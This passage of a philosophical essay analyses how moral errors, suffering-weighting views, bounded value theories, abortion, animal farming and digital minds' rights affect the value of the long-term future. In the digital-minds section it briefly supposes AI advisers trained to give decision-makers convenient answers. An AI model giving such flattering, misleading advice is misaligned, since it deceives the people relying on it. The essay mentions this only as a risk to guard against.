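Some views fall between a pure sum and a pure product. Woodard's *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* discusses accounts of wellbeing on which each component amplifies the value of the others, so a good can have some value on its own and more in combination with others. As a rough illustration, suppose that a future's value is halfway between the average of its scores and their product. A future with four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 is then worth 0.40, compared with 0.75 if all five were 0.9. The single failure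 removes 46% of the value, which is a severe loss but not quite most of it.

### Factors that never reach zero

If a future's value is the product of its scores on several factors, a zero on any one of them makes the whole future worthless. This is plausible for consciousness, because it is hard to see what would be good about a future that nobody experiences. It is much less plausible for diversity, because a universe of happy, free clones may be a great disappointment, but most people would still think it better than an empty one.

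A dispute about individual wellbeing has the same structure. Some philosophers hold that wellbeing consists in taking pleasure in objectively good things, and that neither the pleasure nor the good thing is enough by itself. *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being* raises the problem of harmless pleasures, meaning pleasures in things that are neither bad nor objectively good. Popping bubble wrap might be an example. If such pleasures make a life even slightly better, then a lack of objective worth removes only part of a pleasure's value, so the corresponding factor in the model has a floor above zero.

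Floors greatly limit how much value one error can remove. Suppose each of the five factors varies independently and evenly between 0.5 and 1. The worst result on one factor then halves the value of the future instead of wiping it out. The mean future is worth 0.29 on the value scale, up from 0.05. But the share of mostly-great futures rises only to about 8%, because moderate shortfalls still compound. For example, a future that scores 0.75 on every factor has a product of 0.24.

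When even the worst answer to each question preserves this much value, very good futures remain uncommon, but losing most of the value usually takes several mediocre answers. Someone could therefore accept that few futures are mostly great and still deny that a single mistake is likely to be the reason.

### Who chooses the factors

The results also depend heavily on how many factors there are. If each one varies independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the share of futures that are mostly great is:

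| Number of factors | Mostly-great futures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.08% |

We can't determine from the model which row is right. One person may count happiness as a single factor, while another divides it into joy, contentment and freedom from worry. If the second person treats these as independent, very good futures will look much rarer, though nothing about the futures has changed. Treating them as correlated would avoid this, but we would then need to know how strong the correlations are.

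A disputed moral question also may not correspond to a factor in the product model. Someone who believes that abortion is a grave wrong will probably think that each abortion is a terrible loss, but they need not think that legal abortion makes friendship, art and science less valuable. The model would imply that it does if a society's answer on abortion were one of the factors. For most disputes of this kind, adding up the losses seems more natural than multiplying. Multiplication is more plausible for questions about what gives anything value in the first place, such as whether the inhabitants of a future are conscious.

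### A product of positive factors is never negative

If every factor is between 0 and 1, so is their product. More errors bring the product closer to zero, but never below it. The model can therefore represent a future that loses nearly all of its possible value, but not one that is worse than extinction.

Allowing negative scores does not solve the problem. If every other score were positive, a score of −0.5 for happiness would make the product negative. But if freedom also scored −0.5, the product would be positive again, since −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, and a future of miserable slaves would count as good. To represent a future that is worse than no future, the model needs a separate term for suffering and other bads, subtracted from the value of the goods.

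## When a future becomes worse than no future

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe today's world as a catastrophe from six moral perspectives, but they do not mean that it is worse than extinction. A socialist or an environmentalist would have to think that the world's bads outweigh all its goods combined to consider it worse than extinction. Whether the bads outweigh the goods depends on how much of each there is and how we should weigh them.

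### Wrong acts and bad worlds

People who call a practice monstrous may mean that nobody should take part in it, or that the world would be better without it. Neither claim implies that a world with the practice is worse than a world with no people.

An act can be wrong without making the world worse. Most people think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though four more people would survive. The world can also get worse without anyone acting wrongly, as it does in an earthquake.

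A practice can also make the world much worse and still leave its value far above 0. Suppose a society has goods worth 100 and bads worth 30, for a total of 70, and one practice is responsible for 20 of the 30. Abolishing the practice would raise the total to 90, while extinction would lower it to 0. The total would become negative only if the practice produced bads worth more than 90.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" shows how easily these judgements can be confused. Omelas is a city whose great happiness depends entirely on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave and never return. Readers who sympathise with those who leave may seem to believe that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering as deep as the child's. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) suggests instead that these readers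 think it wrong to use the child in this way and would not want to be complicit. Walking away does nothing for the child, so it is hard to see as an attempt to make the world better.

Mogensen then changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not come from her suffering, though rescuing her would still destroy it. He no longer has the intuition that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that his own intuition about a similar case stays the same after this kind of change, so the test is not conclusive. But anyone who thinks a practice makes the whole world worse than nothing can try imagining the same suffering with no wrongdoer. If their verdict weakens, some of its force came from the wrongness of the practice.

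### What share of bads is too much

Suppose we measure goods and bads in a common unit, such as a year of happy life and a year of miserable life, and it takes k units of goods to cancel one unit of bads. If bads make up a share s of the total, the net value per unit is

(1 − s) − ks = 1 − (1 + k)s.

This is negative when s is greater than 1/(1 + k). If the best feasible future is equally large and contains no bads, the formula also gives the future's position on the value scale. In that case, a future is mostly great only if its share of bads is at most half the share that would reduce its value to 0.

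| Goods needed to cancel one unit of bads (k) | Largest share of bads in a mostly-great future | Share above which the future is negative | Value of a future with 2% bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% | −1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | −19 |

The last column shows how a mistake about k alone could hide a negative future. Moorhouse and MacAskill include a wrong trade-off between happiness and suffering in their list of possible catastrophes. Future decision-makers might let some suffering continue, perhaps out of respect for people's autonomy, when it should weigh extremely heavily. If a society believes that k is 1 and 2% of its life-years are miserable, it will value its future at 0.96 and see little to worry about. If k is actually 100, the same future is about as far below extinction as the best feasible future is above it. Since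 98% of life-years are happy, few people would experience anything wrong themselves.

The opposite mistake could also be ruinous. If the correct figure is 1 but the society believes it is 100, it might decide that dying out is better, and lose a future worth 0.96.

On this model, a future made up entirely of bads is worth −k. If the only alternative to it is the best feasible future, the gamble is worse than extinction when the chance of the bad future exceeds the same fraction, 1/(1 + k). At k = 100, a risk of slightly less than 1% is enough to cancel the value of a 99% chance of the best future.

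These figures mean little until we define a unit. If the unit is a year of bad experience, a year of torture counts the same as a year of mild boredom, though torture is far worse. If we instead measure everything by its moral weight, k is 1 by definition, and the dispute is then over how many units a year of torture contains. It also matters which lives count as goods. On critical-level views, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, so even a future of happy but very short lives could be negative.

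### Suffering that happiness cannot outweigh

Southan points out in *Summary*, a short guide to Mogensen's paper, that even someone who knew exactly how much happiness and suffering a future contained would still have to decide how to weigh them. The philosopher Toby Ord criticized negative utilitarianism and distinguished four versions of it. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes his list and replies to him in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*.

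On the weakest version, suffering counts for more than happiness, but there is an exchange rate between them, as in the table above. On a lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh suffering only up to a certain amount of suffering, beyond which no amount of happiness is enough. On a lexical view, happiness has value but can't outweigh any suffering, so a single headache would make an otherwise blissful future negative. On the absolute view, only suffering counts.

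The value scale can't represent all of these views. If only suffering counts, extinction is at least as good as any other future, so no future can have the value 1. A strictly lexical view violates continuity, one of the four conditions the scale requires.

The lexical threshold view may sound extreme, but Mogensen shows that it follows from premises that many people find plausible. He considers "tortured" lives, which contain extreme suffering, and "lousy" lives, which are only just not worth living. His two main premises are:

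1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. Any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lousy ones.

Suppose a single tortured life were no worse than a million lousy lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million lousy lives, and ten billion no worse than ten million billion. The same holds for any number of lives, which would contradict the first premise. A single tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of lousy lives.

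Suppose a vast number of blissful lives were added to the world. By the second premise, adding enough lousy lives as well would make the whole addition worse than adding nobody. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives, so adding it instead would have the same effect, and no number of blissful lives can compensate for it.

The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that people who exist in both don't affect which is better, and that "at least as good as" is transitive. Giving up the first assumption does not help much, because the argument would still show that some large number of tortured lives is beyond compensation. If that number were ten billion and the future held 10²⁸ people (an estimate Mogensen cites), one tortured life in 10¹⁸ would be enough to reach it.

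Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and it can be avoided by rejecting one of his main premises. One could reject the first and hold that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony, or reject the second and hold that some lives are so good that no number of lousy lives could outweigh them. Neither claim is easy to accept, but I see no reason to find them less credible than the claim that one terrible life could outweigh everything good in the universe.

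*Against negative utilitarianism*, an online post, objects that suffering comes in degrees. Scalding water becomes gradually less painful as it cools, until it is a slight inconvenience. A threshold view implies that at some temperature the pain is so bad that no amount of the pain from very slightly cooler water could outweigh it. The writer Simon Knutsson, whom the post quotes, replies that each addition of happiness might add less value than the last. If the total value of happiness could never exceed 100, no amount of happiness could compensate for suffering worth −101, even though each degree of suffering was only slightly worse than the one below it.

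The usual objection to views that give suffering this much weight is that they favour extinction. The philosopher R. N. Smart argued that someone who cared only about minimising suffering should support destroying the world, since this would cause less suffering than letting life go on. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that one can give suffering priority and still hold other values that forbid destroying the world. It adds that classical utilitarianism has ugly implications too, since on that view creating any amount of extreme suffering is justified if it makes enough happy people even happier. Mogensen similarly notes that a ranking of populations does not determine what we should do, and that the threshold could be a life so terrible that perhaps nobody will ever live it. A future that does contain suffering beyond the threshold is still negative on these views, even if nobody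 may end the world to prevent it, because limits on what we may do don't change the ranking.

### A limit on goods, with bads counted separately

Knutsson's suggestion is close to a bounded view, on which value cannot exceed some fixed limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such views because unbounded ones can seem fanatical. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. A low limit avoids this by giving common-sense utopia at least half the maximum value.

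The limit has to apply to the value humanity adds, because the universe is so large that a limit on its total value would make almost no difference to humanity's small part of it. But limiting humanity's contribution creates another problem, since such a view can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

These views also need a rule for combining goods and bads:

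- Separate aggregation applies one function to the goods and another to the bads, and adds the results: f(goods) + h(bads).
- Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first, and then applies a single function: f(goods − bads).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the two rules on a choice between (a) 10 units of goods with 1 unit of bads, and (b) 5 units of goods with no bads. They don't specify the function, so as a simple example, let f(x) = x/(1 + x), which rises towards a limit of 1 and equals 0.5 at one unit. Let bads count in the same way, but with a minus sign.

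On separate aggregation, (a) is worth 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 and (b) is worth 5/6 ≈ 0.83, so (b) is much better. On joint aggregation, (a) is worth f(9) = 0.90 and (b) is worth 0.83, so (a) is better. The goods in (a) are already close to their limit, so the tenth unit adds less than 0.01. On joint aggregation, the bad only cancels that unit, whereas on separate aggregation the full 0.5 is subtracted. If ten units of goods were still far from the limit, both rules would favour (a).

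### One part in 10²²

On separate aggregation, a tiny share of bads can rule out a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a civilisation spreads across all 10²² stars it could affect and uses one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, for bads. They assume that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit on value and that bads count as heavily as goods, so these bads get at least halfway to the lower limit. The goods are worth almost 1 and the bads take away at least 0.5, so the future falls just short of mostly great.

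Moorhouse and MacAskill put global wealth at $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is about four millionths of a cent.

The function above also shows when such a future becomes negative. The table's third column keeps a lower limit of −1 for bads. The fourth removes that limit, so each star system's worth of bads subtracts 0.5.

| Star systems of bads, out of 10²² | Share of the total | Separate, with a lower limit | Separate, with no lower limit | Joint |
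|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 in 10²² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 in 10²² | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.09 | −4 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 0.001 | −499 | 1.00 |

When goods and bads have equal and opposite limits, a few bads remove almost all the value, but the future does not become negative until there are more bads than goods. Without a lower limit, more than two star systems' worth of bads makes the future negative. The absolute amount of bads then matters more than their share, so growth can turn a good future into a negative one. If one part in a billion is bad, a civilisation of a billion stars is worth 0.5, but one of ten billion is worth −4.

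A lower limit therefore protects a future from becoming negative, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a limit implausible. In a world already close to the limit, further bads would hardly count, so the view could imply that we should add a vast amount of suffering to gain a little happiness. With the function above, a world with 1,000 units of bads and no goods is worth −0.999. Adding a million more units of bads and one unit of goods would raise its value to about −0.5.

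For this reason, they think that separate aggregation without a meaningful lower limit may be the least implausible kind of bounded view. It is also very fussy, meaning that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. A civilisation would have to eliminate bads almost completely, and a few people could ruin the future by creating some, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat. Raising the upper limit would mean that it took more bads to do this, but a single common-sense utopia would then fall far short of that limit, and the view would lose much of its appeal.

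### Subtracting bads from goods first

Joint aggregation produces an easygoing view, on which a wide range of futures is mostly great. For a very large civilisation, almost any surplus of goods brings total value close to its upper limit. If it takes k goods to cancel one bad, the future is still negative when bads exceed a share of 1/(1 + k), but almost every future below that share is now mostly great. With k = 100, a future with 0.9% bads could be close to the best feasible one, while a future with 1.1% would be worse than extinction.

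Moorhouse and MacAskill object to how suddenly a future's value can change under joint aggregation with a low limit. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly balance k million galaxies of goods, so that the future is worth 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. It seems strange that such a small change could matter so much to a civilisation of that size. Any view that lets goods and bads cancel has a point at which one more good makes the total positive, but the jump halfway to the best feasible future is peculiar to this view. Few civilisations would be this finely balanced, but the example counts against the view as an account of what makes one future better than another.

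A lower limit on value also causes trouble. In a world close to that limit, the view could imply that we should take a 50–50 gamble between adding enough goods to cancel the existing bads and adding any amount of further bads, however vast. If the limit is −1 and the current world is worth −0.999, the gamble is worth about −0.5, because the losing outcome can't be worth less than −1.

Removing the lower limit avoids that gamble, but the view may then favour extinction, because goods can add at most 1 to a future's value and there is no limit to how much bads can subtract. Moorhouse and MacAskill use −10,000 as an illustrative value for the worst feasible future on such a view. A one-in-10,000 chance of that future would cancel out a near-certainty of the best one. They add that the view might still oppose human extinction if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our place and were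 even more likely to create a terrible future.

They find it strange that the most plausible easygoing bounded view is so likely to favour extinction. But this is little reason to prefer separate aggregation without a lower limit, which has the same imbalance between goods and bads. That view also counts a huge and overwhelmingly happy civilisation as worse than extinction if slightly more than two of its 10²² star systems are used for bads, while joint aggregation would place the same civilisation almost at the top of the scale.

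## Abortion, animals and digital minds: errors about who counts

A society can't weigh goods against bads correctly if it leaves out some of the beings who experience them, or if it includes things that experience nothing. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. People dispute the moral status of foetuses, farmed animals and digital minds, and a mistake about any of these groups affects all its members. How much value the future loses depends on how many beings are affected, how much each one loses, what share of all value this represents, and how long the mistake lasts.

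### What a foetus loses

In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) argued on secular grounds that almost all abortions are as seriously wrong as killing an innocent adult. He held that killing an adult is wrong because it deprives the victim of all the experiences, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of their life. A typical foetus has a future of the same kind, he argued, so killing it inflicts the same kind of loss.

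Marquis's theory explains why we think killing is among the worst crimes, why people who are dying young think their death is bad for them, and why it is wrong to kill infants. It does not rely on the foetus being human, so it implies that killing an intelligent alien with a future like ours would be equally wrong. Marquis leaves open whether some animals have such futures. He also thinks that a patient who faces only pain and wants to die may lose nothing by being killed.

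Most replies try to explain the wrongness of killing in a way that leaves foetuses out. Personhood theories base it on a mental capacity that a foetus lacks, such as self-awareness. The philosopher Michael Tooley held that a being has a right to life only if it can desire to go on existing. Marquis objects that someone who is drugged or temporarily unconscious may be unable to care about their future and still have a right to it. Personhood theories also struggle to explain why it is wrong to kill newborn babies, who can't form such a desire either.

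Another reply is that killing is wrong because it interrupts a life already in progress, and a foetus has no experiences or projects to interrupt. Marquis answers that the past is irrelevant, because killing a patient with a good future is wrong whether they spent the last month happily or in a coma. This seems right about the coma, but the patient, unlike an early foetus, had a mental life before it, with memories and plans that they will take up again.

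On the philosopher Jeff McMahan's account of "time-relative interests", the richer a being's mental life, the stronger its interest in continuing to live (Blackshaw and Rodger, 2019, *The Problem of Spontaneous Abortion*). A foetus could then have moral status but lose much less by dying than a child does.

Many people also wonder whether Marquis's theory condemns contraception, which prevents valuable futures. He replies that before conception there is nobody to lose anything, since millions of combinations of sperm and egg are possible and there is no reason to pick out one as the victim. He allows that something similar may also apply very early in pregnancy, when it may be unclear whether a definite individual exists yet. The blog post *Abortion Is Fine* puts the end of this period at about day 14, after which an embryo can no longer divide into twins.

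In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that a foetus is a person from conception, and argued that abortion can still be permissible. In her example, you wake up to find that strangers have connected a famous violinist to your kidneys, and he will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Thomson thought you may disconnect him, because his right to life does not give him a right to use your body. Marquis's paper assumes that the permissibility of abortion depends on the status of the foetus, so it does not address this argument. In *An Argument That Abortion Is Wrong*, he suggests that the right to life is stronger than the right to control one's body, because losing one's life is worse than losing one kind of control over one's body for nine months. Thomson's defenders can accept this comparison and still deny that the right to life gives anyone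 a claim on another person's body.

However, Thomson's argument matters less for the value of the future than for the morality of abortion, because a right to abortion doesn't settle how much value is lost. Even if women are permitted to end their pregnancies, a future in which many valuable lives end early might still be worse than one in which they continue.

### About a third of possible lives

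About 73 million pregnancies, or 29% of the total, end in abortion each year, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Abortion* (2025). The estimate comes from a statistical model that covers 1990 to 2019.

If every abortion prevented one birth, and nothing else changed, there would be about 203 million births a year instead of 130 million. Abortions would then account for

73 / (130 + 73) ≈ 36%

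of the lives that could have been lived. But some of the pregnancies would have ended in miscarriage anyway, and some women who have an abortion later have a child they would not otherwise have had.

| Assumption | Share of possible lives lost |
|---|---|
| Every abortion prevents one birth | 36% |
| Without abortion, these pregnancies would have ended in birth as often as other pregnancies do | 29% |
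| Every abortion prevents one birth, but a later birth replaces half of them | 22% |

The second row probably allows for too many miscarriages, since many miscarriages happen before a woman would have had an abortion. The third row's figure of half is only an illustration.

If value is the sum of the value in people's lives, a world that loses 36% of all possible lives still has 64% of the value it could have had. The loss would be enormous, but it would not by itself stop a future from being mostly great. It also could not make the total negative, because a life that is never lived contributes zero.

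Someone might object that killing is bad in itself, in addition to the future it takes away. The world would then fall below half of its possible value if this extra badness, per abortion, were more than 0.39 times the value of a good life, and would become worse than extinction if it were about 1.8 times that value. Marquis gives no support for counting this extra badness, because on his account the lost future is what makes killing wrong. A pro-life view could reach the lower threshold if it gave great weight to injustice itself, but it would need a further argument for that weight.

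The 36% figure also does not quite measure moral status. Contraception prevents lives too, and someone who only wants as many good lives as possible should regret those missing lives just as much. Marquis, by contrast, thinks abortion has a victim and contraception does not. If a woman has an abortion at 20 and a child at 30 whom she would not otherwise have had, the number of lives is unchanged, but on his view the abortion still deprives someone of their whole future.

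### The embryos that die naturally

Some opponents of abortion measure what is at stake by counting deaths. The American campaign group Students for Life calls abortion the leading cause of death in the world, responsible for 52% of all deaths in 2025 (*73 Million Deaths Not Enough WHO Calls for Expanding Abortion Access*, 2026). Its total includes deaths from abortion and deaths after birth, but not embryos that die naturally.

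Ord (2008), in *The scourge*, argues that anyone who gives embryos full moral status must also count the embryos that die naturally. More than 60% of embryos die before birth, most within weeks of conception and often before the woman knows she is pregnant. If each has the same moral status as an adult, natural embryo loss is one of the greatest problems of our time, and we should do almost everything we can to prevent it. Ord expects most people to find this unbelievable, and concludes that they should give up the claim that embryos have full moral status.

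His figures are a loss rate of 63% and 133 million births a year. If those births are the 37% that survive, about 226 million embryos die each year. Blackshaw and Rodger, who defend the pro-life view, accept the 63% for the sake of argument but note that perhaps a third of these losses never involved a human organism, because no embryo formed. Excluding those leaves about 151 million deaths a year. The loss rate is very uncertain. They cite a review that puts it at 40–60%, which would mean between 89 and 200 million losses a year before excluding cases where no embryo formed.

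Counting the 151 million embryos that die naturally each year lowers abortion's share of all deaths from 52% to about 25%. Of 354 million embryos a year, 130 million would be born, 73 million would be aborted and the rest would die naturally. On this count, the world already loses 63% of the lives that begin, and would still lose 43% if nobody had an abortion. So the view that all embryos count equally can support the claim that most of the value is missing, but most of that loss would come from natural deaths.

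Marquis's theory leads to a smaller number, because it protects embryos that would have had a valuable future, and many that die naturally would not have. About half of natural embryo deaths, or 75 million a year, stem from an abnormal number of chromosomes, according to Practical Ethics' *Should Evangelicals Support IVF* (2024). If we simplify by assuming that none of these embryos could have developed into people with lives like ours, but that the rest could have, the theory counts roughly 75 million natural deaths a year, about as many as die by abortion.

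Blackshaw and Rodger do not find Ord's conclusion absurd. Pro-life campaigners already think induced abortion is one of humanity's most serious problems, so they can accept that natural embryo loss is another. High mortality is also no evidence of low moral status, since infants mattered no less in times and places where half of them died. Blackshaw and Rodger still think campaigners may concentrate on abortion, because nobody can yet prevent the chromosomal defects that cause most natural losses, and because killing may be worse than letting die. These arguments answer the charge of hypocrisy well, but they are less useful on the value of a future, since an embryo that dies naturally loses the same future as one that somebody kills.

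Ord replied to an earlier group of critics that his argument does not require embryos to have as much to lose as adults, and also works with weaker claims about their status. That is plausible given the number of deaths. If 151 million embryos a year each lost only a tenth as much as an adult who dies, the total loss would equal that from about 15 million adult deaths.

A common thought experiment suggests giving embryos less weight. In the Embryo Rescue Case, which Crummett discusses in *Is Abortion the Only Issue?*, a fire breaks out and you can save either one child or a tray full of embryos. Most people would save the child. Pro-life philosophers usually agree, but say there may be reasons for this other than a difference in moral status. The child might suffer in the fire, for example, or have more to lose. But if these reasons can make one child outweigh many embryos, they also make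 abortion matter less compared with other causes of death, even if all embryos have full moral status.

### Unwanted motherhood and the end of the dispute

Williams mentions the opposite error. He says around a million American women a year become pregnant by accident and decide to raise the child, often giving up plans for their education, career or marriage. Many presumably do so because their culture has taught them that it is right. If foetuses have no moral significance, Williams thinks their culture is responsible for derailing millions of lives.

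The error would be larger if a society prevented all abortions. If 73 million women a year had to continue an unwanted pregnancy, and each lost a tenth of the value of her life as a result, the loss would equal 7.3 million whole lives a year, or about 6% of the lives that now begin. The true loss could be higher or lower, and those who value equality and control over one's own body will count the coercion as a further wrong. Still, each woman would have to lose about as much as a whole life for this error to match the largest figure on the other side, partly because, on Marquis's view, each aborted foetus loses a whole life. If that view is false, the comparison gives no reason to restrict abortion.

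A legal ban would probably not reduce the number of abortions. WHO states that restricting access makes abortions less safe but does not make them less common. Fewer than one safe abortion in 100,000 ends in the woman's death, compared with more than 200 in 100,000 in regions where unsafe abortion is common. Countries with strict laws also differ from others in income and access to contraception, so we should be cautious about inferring what a ban would do in any one country. But a society could adopt the pro-life view, ban abortion, and end up with just as many abortions and more women dying from them.

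Better contraception could reduce both without anyone changing their mind about moral status. According to WHO's *Abortion*, there are 121 million unintended pregnancies a year, and six in ten end in abortion, which accounts for practically all of the 73 million abortions a year. If contraception prevented nine in ten unintended pregnancies, and the rest ended in abortion as often as now, there would be only about 7 million abortions a year. Artificial wombs might one day let a woman end a pregnancy without ending the foetus's life. This would answer Thomson's point about the use of a woman's body, though some women would still object to having a genetic child they did not want to exist.

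Technology could reduce natural losses too, perhaps by screening embryos, as Practical Ethics suggests for future IVF. Abortion would reduce the value of a very long future by a third only if unwanted pregnancy remained about as common as it is now for most of that time, which seems unlikely in a technically advanced civilisation. So even if abortion is a grave wrong today, it is unlikely to be the error that ruins the next million years.

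### Farmed animals

Marquis supports his argument by comparing it with the case against cruelty to animals. Hurting us for no good reason is wrong because we suffer. Animals suffer too, so hurting them for no good reason is also wrong. Neither argument requires the victim to be a person. One can also accept the point about suffering without deciding whether a pig has a future like ours, because an animal's suffering is bad whatever we think about its death.

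Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering caused by farming may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing from modern progress, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

To see what this would take, suppose that 80 billion land animals pass through farms each year and live for four months on average, since most are chickens that farmers kill at a few weeks old. This gives about 27 billion years of animal life, compared with 8 billion years of human life. Suppose also that all the animals are miserable. Let a year of average human life be worth 1 and a year of farmed life be worth −w. The total for each calendar year, in billions, is then

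8 − 27w,

which is negative when w is greater than 0.3.

| Badness of a year of farmed life (w), compared with the goodness of a year of human life | Share of human value it cancels |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.15 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 101% |
| 1 | 338% |

Animal farming is a much better candidate than abortion for making the present world worse than nothing, because abortion removes possible goods, while farming adds bad things that can, in large enough numbers, outweigh everything else.

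The result depends on w, which combines how intense the misery is compared with the happiness of an ordinary human life and how much weight an animal's experience should have. If farmed life is ten times as bad as human life is good, the total becomes negative when animal experience has only 3% of the weight of human experience. If most farmed animals have lives that are only slightly bad, the weight would have to be far higher to make the total negative. If their lives are slightly good, farming adds value, and abolishing it would be a loss. Whether life is good or bad may well differ between a hen in a cage and a cow on pasture.

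The weight itself is much harder to settle. A chicken has very roughly one four-hundredth as many neurons as a human. The following estimates assume that all farmed animals are chickens and that a chicken's life is as bad as a human life is good. If weight is proportional to the number of neurons, farming would cancel less than 1% of human value. If weight grows with the square root of that number, it would cancel 17%. If equally intense suffering matters equally in any animal, farming would outweigh human value more than three times over. Nobody knows whether counting neurons is the right approach. Fish die in greater numbers than land animals, so including them could lower the break-even point a good deal, but whether and how much they suffer is more disputed.

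Williams makes a similar calculation. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing 100 million pigs a year in the United States is as bad as killing a million people, which meets his threshold for a moral catastrophe. Yet in the table, a weight of 0.01 removes only 3% of human value, even when every farmed land animal in the world is included. Williams also mentions that rights might begin at a single threshold of consciousness, low enough to include pigs, in which case the United States would have 100 million victims with full rights every year.

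Moorhouse and MacAskill compare animal suffering with the gains in human wellbeing rather than with all human value, so less suffering is needed to outweigh them. But the difference is not large if we add up wellbeing over everyone alive. Two centuries ago there were about a billion people. If their lives were half as good as ours on average, human value has risen from 0.5 to 8 on the scale used here. A w of 0.28 would cancel the whole gain, and 0.14 would cancel half of it. Anyone who thinks that a chicken's misery matters much less than this can reject the claim that the world has made no progress and still think that animal farming is the worst thing humans do.

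The opposite error seems minor by comparison. If animals turn out not to matter, a society that gave up farming them would have lost some enjoyable food, some income and some traditions for no good reason. Even a loss of 1% of human wellbeing would be small next to most of the possible losses in the table. This error would be serious only if a society went much further, for instance by putting the interests of insects ahead of its own survival.

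Whether factory farming would last is less clear than with abortion. A rich civilisation could probably make meat without animals, and it would have good reason to do so in space, where raising animals would waste scarce resources. If farming stayed on Earth while people settled other star systems, it would become a tiny part of civilisation as a whole. On some bounded views even a tiny share of bads would cause a large loss, but on most other views the loss would be small. However, animals can't speak or organise against their own oppression, as slaves and women could. Cheaper food might end animal farming without changing the belief that allowed it, and a society that still held that belief could apply it to other beings.

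### Digital minds

A digital being is a mind that runs on a computer. Nobody knows whether such a mind could be conscious. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future may contain vast numbers of digital beings, which would then probably far outnumber biological ones. If so, and if digital beings matter morally, most of the value of the future would depend on how their lives went. Abortion and animal farming differ mainly in that their share of the total value should shrink as a civilisation grows.

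One possible error is to grant digital beings too few rights. People might keep treating them like today's software, as property that the owner can use, change or delete. Digital beings might suffer, but even without suffering, the loss would be enormous if their lives were much less good than they could have been.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe wrongs that would remain even if digital beings enjoyed their lives. Owning a being with moral status may be wrong in itself, even if it wants to do its work. In the 2025 paper *Against willing servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that designing such beings to serve us willingly would violate their autonomy. The inequality between humans and digital beings might also be unjust. And if death is bad in itself, a society that routinely switched digital beings off, or changed them so much that they didn't survive as the same beings, would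 cause this harm on an enormous scale.

On Marquis's account of killing, pausing a digital being and restarting it later would be like putting a patient under anaesthetic, since the being would keep its future. Deleting it would take that future away. But if its owner created it for a ten-minute task and never meant to run it for longer, it is hard to say what future it has lost. Perhaps it lost nothing, because it was never going to live longer, or perhaps it lost centuries of good life that its owner could easily have given it. A billion such deletions could be trivial or catastrophic, depending on the answer.

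The other error is to grant digital beings too many rights. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that gives them full rights, including the vote. The digital population could grow much faster than the human one. If it began at 100 million and doubled every year, it would exceed ten billion after seven years. Digital beings would soon be the majority of voters and eventually control most of society. If there is something distinctively important in human values, this could destroy almost everything worthwhile.

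An example shows how much value we could lose through either error. Suppose there are 1,000 digital beings for every human, each using as many resources as a human, and that value is proportional to the resources used well. Suppose also that digital beings, if they matter, can have lives as good as human ones, and that humans could use all the resources well for themselves if digital beings feel nothing.

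| The facts | Society treats digital beings as property | Society gives them full rights and an equal share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Digital beings have moral status | 0.10 if their lives are a tenth as good as they could be | 1 |
| Digital beings feel nothing and have no moral status | 1 | 0.001 |

A wrong answer loses 90% of the value in one case and 99.9% in the other. The first can also make the future negative. If digital lives were a tenth as bad as they could have been good, the total value would be about −0.10. With 1,000 digital lives for each human, very slight misery in each would outweigh every happy human life.

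The two errors are not exact opposites, because the table combines the question of whether digital beings have moral status with the question of what they would do with power. They could be conscious and fully deserve rights, and still use the resources for things of little value. The top right cell would then be far below 1. On the other hand, digital beings with good values might run society better than we would.

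This suggests granting digital beings some rights but not others. A society could protect them from suffering and deletion, but limit how fast they can multiply or how much political power they have. If they matter, this would avoid much of the harm of treating them as property, and if they do not, less would be lost than by handing over control. But if digital beings are our moral equals, denying them the vote makes them permanent second-class citizens, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about unjust inequality would still fully apply.

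Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that future decision-makers could persuade themselves that digital beings are mere tools, perhaps with the help of AI advisers trained to give convenient answers. Even if some people held the right views and wanted to act on them, a majority or a powerful minority could stop them.

An error about digital minds could also last much longer than one about abortion or animals. Contraception could make most abortions unnecessary and cheap substitutes could replace farmed meat, but material abundance would not by itself free the digital workers it depended on. Their owners would have a strong interest in keeping them, and could design them to be content to be owned. If digital beings were instead given the vote and became a permanent majority, humans could not reverse that decision without their consent.

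## Environmental destruction and the opposite error

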